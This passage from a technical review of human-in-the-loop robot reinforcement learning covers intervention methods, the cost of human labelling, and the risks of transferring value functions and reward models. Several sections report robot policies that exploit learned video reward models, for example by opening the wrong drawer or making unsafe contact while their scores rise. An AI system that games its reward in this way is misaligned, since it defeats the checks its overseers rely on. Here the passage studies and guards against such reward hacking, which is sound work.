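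If help works well early on, the robot's own policy might never get enough practice. So the software makes the policy work unaided for short periods, and lengthens those periods when the policy keeps up with the demonstration. While the robot learned to move a ring, its policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91%, and its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

The table shows averages over five tasks, with 60 trials per task for each method.

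| Method | Success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

Training UniIntervene++ took 29 to 131 minutes per task. On the ring task, which took the longest, a person controlled the robot for 0.3% of the time, or about 24 seconds. With HIL-SERL, the share was 39%, which would be about 51 minutes in a run of the same length. A person still has to be available to stop the robot in an emergency, and these percentages do not count that time.

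Most of the reduction came from replacing human help with automatic help, and the two together still accounted for 56% of training steps. Without the task program, success fell to zero on both tasks the researchers tested this way. With the program and controllers chosen at random in fixed proportions, success was 75% and 80%, compared with 88% and 85% for the full system. Learning the values helped, but the program mattered far more. The human-control figure does not include the work of preparing the program.

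The HIL-SERL baseline also varied between the two studies. On whiteboard wiping, its operator controlled 30.5% of steps in the first study and 63.1% in the second, although both used the same type of robot. Such percentages probably depend heavily on the operator and the set-up, so comparisons between studies are unreliable.

### Learning from imperfect interventions

Once a person has taken over, a value function can help decide which parts of the intervention the robot should learn from. *ROVE* (2026) applies this to a humanoid robot, which is hard to control remotely. An operator wearing motion-capture equipment has to match the robot's pose before taking over, and may then hesitate or pull the robot's hand back. A robot that copies the whole intervention will also learn the hesitation.

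The critic first trains on a large collection of robot demonstrations and first-person video of people. It then trains on robot attempts, interventions and 180 videos of people, all from the target task. It learns state values (V) rather than action values (Q) because human video contains no robot actions.

The critic's estimates lean towards the better outcomes in the data. The squared error has a weight of 0.7 when an outcome is better than the estimate and 0.3 when it is worse. If half the attempts from a state end with a return of −20 and half with −100, the ordinary average is −60 and this estimate is −44. The critic then estimates the advantage of each short sequence of actions. Training marks the top 30% as good examples, whether they came from the person or the robot.

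Over three rounds of practice and intervention, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% for erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% for putting bread in a toaster. *ROVE* had the highest average success rate among the methods that learned from this experience. HG-DAgger, which copies human corrections directly, did worse than the original policy trained only on demonstrations.

A human supervisor decided when to intervene, and people controlled the robot 25.5% of the time in the whiteboard attempts and 4.5% in the toaster attempts. The work reports no reduction in interventions. It also does not compare the critic with one trained without the general pretraining, so we cannot tell how much that pretraining contributed.

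*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses interventions to correct the critic itself. When a person takes over, training lowers the estimated advantage of up to ten actions just before the takeover, or about one second of behaviour. A separate model, trained on successful human behaviour, keeps the critic from undervaluing that behaviour. The method also learns a region of actions close to those people have used. The robot can choose whichever action in this region the critic values most, even if a person would have acted differently, but training pushes it back towards human behaviour when it leaves the region.

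The table shows success without human help on a UR5e arm after training with 20 demonstrations per task. Each figure covers 60 trials.

| Task | ReF-HIL | HG-DAgger | SiLRI | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 100% | 86.7% | 55.0% | 16.7% |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 100% | 76.7% | 36.7% | 1.7% |
| Fit a gear | 95.0% | 38.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Pick up and insert a plug | 91.7% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
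| Route two cables | 95.0% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

ReF-HIL first reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of training, depending on the task. On the plug task this took about 41 minutes, and interventions then fell to zero. Without the changes to value learning, success at cable routing fell from 95% to 46.7%. The limit on actions helped less consistently, and removing it raised success at gear fitting to 100%.

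HIL-SERL's results here are surprisingly poor, given that in AutoSERL's tests it learned to insert a plug in all 50 trials after eight minutes. The robot in those tests started in a fixed position about 15 cm from its target, while the robot in Luo and colleagues' test started from varied positions and had to pick up the plug first. This difference may explain some of the gap, but it also means that ReF-HIL's large lead may not hold elsewhere. A person decided when to intervene. The critic was trained from scratch on each task and only a general image encoder came from earlier training, so transfer between tasks does not explain the saving.

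### What crosses from one task to another

| Method | Reused from elsewhere | New for each task | What decides when to step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety critic | Estimated risk of failure | Further training of the policy | The critic, without a person |
| ThriftyDAgger | No value function | Demonstrations and risk estimate | Novelty and risk |
| UniIntervene | General vision and language networks | Recovery memory | Trend in value, with a person as backstop |
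| UniIntervene++ | No value function | Values for each kind of help, demonstrations and task program | Learned values, with a person as backstop |
| ROVE | Critic trained on robot and human video | Robot attempts, interventions and human videos | A person |
| ReF-HIL | General image encoder | Critic and 20 demonstrations | A person |
| AutoSERL | No value function | One demonstration, recovery points and success labels | Fixed rules |

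Only the safety critic and ROVE's critic are value functions transferred from other tasks, and neither experiment used them to decide when to call a person. Reward-DAgger comes closer because it requests help based on Robometer's scores. With the figures in the example above, at least one in five alarms must be real for calling a person to be worthwhile, but only about one in six of RynnValue's alarms was real.

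A team can test an old value function with little extra effort while an operator is still watching the robot. The software records when it would have called the operator but does not interrupt, and the team compares those times with the operator's takeovers. The team can then count how many takeovers each threshold would have missed and how many extra calls it would have made. Takeovers are an imperfect standard because some attempts would have succeeded anyway, so the operator should occasionally let a doubtful but safe attempt run to the end. The team needs to repeat this test, like the one with 50 comparisons, as the robot's behaviour changes.

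## Measuring the human work saved and detecting harmful transfer

Watching a robot, checking its reward model and repeating failed runs all take human time, so the number of labels saved on a new task overstates what transfer saves. A fuller account of the human work for each new task is

work per task = S/n + L + M + R

With transfer, the human work for a new task is S/n + L + M + R. S is the work people did on source tasks for reuse, and n is the number of tasks that reuse it. L is the work of labelling on the new task, M is the work of supervision, and R is the average work of repairing failures. Transfer saves human work when this total is lower than the human work needed to learn the task from scratch.

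The table applies the rule to two tasks, counting only labels. Transfer cuts the number of labels by 95% in both, the 20-fold reduction that Hejna and Sadigh reported.

| | Expensive task | Cheap task |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from scratch | 25,000 | 1,000 |
| Labels with transfer | 1,250 | 50 |
| Labels saved per task | 23,750 | 950 |
| Task that pays back 10,000 source labels | 1st | 11th |
| Task that pays back 1.5 million source labels | 64th | 1,579th |

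Ten tasks that need few labels save 9,500 labels in total, 500 fewer than the initial 10,000, so transfer produces a net saving only from the eleventh task. The last row uses the number of source labels in Hejna and Sadigh's experiment, which a script generated, so it applies only if people have to provide those labels.

*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* makes the same distinction for training time. The 2020 survey uses "weak transfer" when the learning curve counts only time spent on the target task, and "strong transfer" when it also counts time spent on source tasks. Most reported savings in human labels are weak transfer, since they leave out the labels collected on source tasks.

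### Converting labels to hours

Different kinds of feedback take different amounts of time. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), 25 people designed signals for a robot, spending an average of 27 seconds on each query they answered and 9 seconds on each behaviour they chose to try out. *Beyond Labels* (2026) therefore measures the effort of answering a question in expected seconds, which increase with the number of items a person has to rank or choose from.

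Even the time spent per comparison varies between studies. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed 3 to 5 seconds. Hejna and Sadigh's expert user, who trained four policies at once on each task, spent about 9 to 11 seconds if every policy used its full allowance of questions, but that includes time waiting for the policies to train.

Measuring work in hours also makes it possible to include supervision and repairs. On the task where each comparison takes four seconds, transfer saves 63 minutes. Suppose it also requires 10 minutes of extra checks per task, and one transfer in ten fails and takes five hours to diagnose and retrain, which averages 30 minutes per task. The saving then falls to 23 minutes, and it takes 29 tasks instead of 11 to recover the 11 hours spent on source labelling.

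These figures are easy to collect if the labelling software records when each question appears and when the person answers. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that standard preference datasets for language models don't yet include response times, although recording them takes little work.

### Why reported savings can be too high

Tests with scripted teachers that never make mistakes can overstate how much human work a method saves. *B-Pref* (2021) found that existing methods learned efficiently from such teachers but did poorly when the teachers made human-like errors. These included random mistakes, skipped questions, ties, and giving too much weight to the end of a clip. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts these errors to a newer method. Random errors average out better over 1,000 labels than over 50, so a test without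 errors may favour the method that uses fewer labels.

How well human labels work compared with scripted ones varies by task. Christiano and colleagues found that, on simulated robots, human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted labels to just as efficient. On one four-legged robot, human labels were better, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. When Luu and colleagues replaced scripted labels with human ones on seven datasets, the average score fell only from 78.6 to 75.5, but the score on one walking dataset fell from 108.1 to 90.8.

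The written reward may also differ from what people want. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), most volunteers preferred the lower-scoring clip in some comparisons, even though they could see both scores, because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. On a simulated door-opening task in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), the agent with the highest total reward had a relatively low success rate, so a scripted teacher based on that reward would prefer the wrong behaviour.

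A weak from-scratch baseline also inflates the apparent savings. Hejna and Sadigh report a 20-fold reduction relative to the largest number of labels used in the original PEBBLE experiments, which may be more than PEBBLE needs. On the Meta-World tasks, they tested PEBBLE with that number and with a twentieth of it, but not with any number in between.

Baselines have also improved since PEBBLE, as Ghosh and colleagues' method shows. If a better method learns the 1,000-label task from 500 labels, transfer saves only 450 labels per task, and the total saved first exceeds the 10,000 source labels on the 23rd task.

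### When old values misdirect exploration

Transfer can also leave the agent worse off than if it had learned from scratch. If the corridor's reward moves from cell 5 to cell 1, the agent still heads right because of its old values. It predicts a return of 0.9 from cell 3 but collects nothing. A persistent gap between predicted and actual returns is a warning sign, but it isn't conclusive, since an unskilled agent can also fall short of correct values. The evidence is stronger if the agent keeps going back to highly valued states without succeeding, while an agent without the old values explores more widely and learns faster.

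*Visual Transfer between Atari Games using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows why the comparison must continue throughout training. An agent learning a game from scratch took 435 epochs to reach a set score. Two ways of transferring from another game cut this to 357 and 319 epochs, while two others raised it to 746 and 872. None of the four improved the agent's initial performance, so a test at the start could not have distinguished the helpful transfers from the harmful ones.

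### When a reward model fails with a new policy

A new policy begins with clumsy behaviour that may be rare in an old reward model's training data. To test the effect of this, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained a reward model alongside one agent, froze it, and used it to train a second agent from scratch on the same task. The labels were scripted, so the researchers could compare both agents on the true reward.

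McKinney and colleagues gave the first agent between 1 million and 8 million steps of practice on a simulated running robot, keeping the number of labels the same. With more practice, the first agent improved but the second got worse. At 8 million steps, most of the labelled clips showed good running, and few showed the stages between bad and good running. They suggest that the reward model overfitted to good behaviour and was a poor guide for agents just starting to learn.

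A different problem appeared in a small grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The first agent rarely visited the outer room, so few labels covered it, and the reward model gave some unfamiliar states very high scores. Some second agents did better than the first, but almost as many earned close to no reward. Averaging five reward models reduced the false high scores, and all the second agents then did at least as well as their predecessors. These were simple environments, and the averaged models could still share a mistake.

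A team can run the same retraining test on the source task before transferring a reward model. The test takes computing time, but a person only has to judge the second agent's final behaviour. A reward model that fails on the source task is unlikely to be reliable on another.

Training for longer can expose further errors in a corrected reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, agents retrained with corrected rewards reached near-optimal results in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But the glucose monitoring results deteriorated when the new agent trained for many more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward.

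Collecting new labels during training helps because they cover the agent's new behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long, repetitive rallies.

### When success and harm rise together

A policy can learn a harmful habit even while its success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used frozen reward models that score video to train a simulated robot to open a cabinet's middle drawer. The upper drawer was already partly open, and the robot sometimes pulled that one instead. The table shows the results over 512 starting positions.

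| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| True task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% |

A team that looked only at the success rate would conclude that Robometer had worked. The problem also appeared when the researchers ran the trained policies on a real robot. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion.

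The scores before training explain the increase. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32, because most other failures made little progress. Training that stays close to the original policy changes the share of each outcome roughly in proportion to

old share × exp( score/β )

where a smaller β means stronger training. Suppose β is 0.5 and every outcome gets its average score, which works out at about 0.18 for the other failures. The formula then raises successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while other failures fall from 69% to 47%. Both of the higher-scoring outcomes replace the low-scoring one. If wrong-object failures get the very highest scores, stronger training replaces successes as well. In a more restricted version of the experiment, two runs reached that point and success fell.

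Ordinary accuracy tests miss this problem. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. Wrong-drawer failures made up 17% of all failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure.

Luo and colleagues turned the explanation into a test that a team can run before training. The initial policy makes 120 to 512 attempts, and a person or simulator marks each one as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. The reward model is unsafe if it scores wrong-object failures higher on average than the attempts they could replace. In the drawer task, wrong-object failures could replace any attempt, so the comparison is with all attempts. In a stacking task, the robot chose between two cubes by position, so attempts with the wrong cube mainly replaced attempts with the right one.

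The test predicted the result in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. In the stacking arrangement it flagged, wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69%. Marking the attempts would take a person 20 to 85 minutes at ten seconds per video.

Weaker training only slowed the increase in wrong-object failures. In simulation, the researchers fixed the reward by returning every object not named in the instruction to its original position before Robometer scored the images. Training then ended with wrong-drawer failures at 16.0% and success at 31.3%. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if another object moved, did not work for the drawers because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

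### When unsafe behaviour scores well

A robot can also handle the right object badly. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three reward models with human judgments of real robot attempts. On picking and placing, the models' rankings of pairs of attempts matched people's 72% to 77% of the time. On tasks with tools, they matched only 52% to 62% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

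In one video, the robot had to lift a lid and put it on a table without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept giving high rewards because the robot was still making progress. In another video, two of the models kept raising their scores as nuts spilled outside a plate. Models can also give high scores when a robot uses the wrong object. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that should have put an onion in a pot but put an egg on it instead. The correct score was 1 out of 5, but two versions of RoboReward gave it 4 and 5.

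Tian and colleagues attribute the problem to a shortage of recorded failures. They gave one of the models, which used GPT-5, examples of failures on the test tasks. Written descriptions barely helped, while videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. Adding a score for each moment of the failed attempts improved accuracy by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. The gain may be smaller on tasks without such examples. Newer models may also need less help, although Liang and colleagues found with RRM-Bench-1K that scores given during an attempt follow the attempt's progression more closely than the task's actual state.

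### Running a from-scratch control

A test of transfer should compare three agents: one with the transferred model, one trained from scratch with the same few labels, and one trained from scratch with as many labels as it needs. All three should have the same learning algorithm, image encoder and amount of practice. Otherwise the whole improvement could come from something else, such as a better encoder. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) points out that a headline success rate does not show where a gain came from.

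The results should show success against human hours, counted both with and without the hours spent on the source tasks. Each agent needs several training runs, because one lucky run can reverse the comparison.

Training from scratch as a control uses the labels that transfer is supposed to save. A team that expects many similar tasks can run this control on one or two representative tasks, then use the new labels as source data for the rest. For a single task that needs few labels, learning from scratch may take less work than testing whether transfer helps.

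### Checking the policy during training

The check before transfer covers only early behaviour, so people also need to judge what the policy does as it learns. At each check during training, a person marks the 50 most recent attempts as successes, harmful failures or other failures, without seeing the learned scores. Harmful failures include using the wrong object, unsafe contact and damage. The team should write down these definitions before training starts.

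Behaviour usually changes fastest at the start. Christiano and colleagues halved the rate of labelling each time the amount of training doubled, so each doubling received the same number of labels. A team can space its checks the same way, after 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 attempts. The marks given in these checks can also help retrain the reward model, but the team then needs new ones to test it.

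The invented results below show why a check needs more than one measure.

| Attempts so far | Average learned score | Success | Harmful failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 18% | 14% |
| 500 | 0.38 | 24% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 30% | 22% |
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 34% | 32% |

The learned score and the success rate both improve at every check, but by the last check, harmful failures have more than doubled. Samples of 50 attempts can't detect small changes. A success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, and a policy with no accidents in 50 attempts could still cause accidents in almost 6% of attempts. Detecting rare but serious accidents requires dedicated sensors or a person watching.

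### When to stop

The team should set a stopping rule before training begins. A reasonable one would pause training if any of these happens:

- Harmful failures rise by 15 percentage points or more from their starting level.
- The learned score rises at two checks in a row while success does not.
- The agent falls clearly behind the from-scratch control after the same number of human hours.
- Training reaches the largest number of steps at which the team has tested the reward model.

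Repeated checks will sometimes raise a false alarm, so a person should mark another 50 attempts before the team abandons a run. But the team should stop training immediately after an accident that could injure someone or break equipment. In the table, harmful failures have risen by 18 points after 2,000 attempts. If a second sample confirms the rise, the team should go back to the policy saved after 500 attempts and correct the reward before continuing. Saving the policy at every check makes this possible.

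### Fading out or dropping the old model

How to remove an old model depends on how the agent uses it.

| What the agent reuses | How to fade it out | How to drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied starting values | Reduce their weight as the agent gains experience | Relearn the values from stored experience |
| Shaping potential | Keep it fixed within each phase of training and use a smaller one in the next | Remove it and relearn the values from stored experience |
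| Value at the end of a short horizon | Look further ahead | Use the full horizon |
| Reward model | Give old labels less weight as new ones arrive | Train on new labels only and rescore stored experience |

Turning off a shaping reward without relearning the values leaves the states that the old model favoured undervalued, because shaping lowers the learned value of each state by its potential.

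For a reward model, a team could multiply the weight of each old label by 100/(100 + n), where n is the number of new labels. After 100 new labels, the old ones count half as much as they did at first. The team should also keep 50 new labels out of training. Once a model trained only on the other new labels predicts these 50 at least as well as a model trained on both old and new labels, the old labels are no longer helping. Hejna and Sadigh expect a fresh reward model to do better from the start if the new task is very different from the old ones.

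If several source tasks contribute, only one may be causing the harm. *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (2020) mentions letting a person choose the relevant sources or having the software learn how much to weight each. A team can also remove one source at a time and compare the predictions on the 50 labels it kept out of training. The hours spent on this, and on any abandoned run, belong in R when the team decides whether to reuse the model again.
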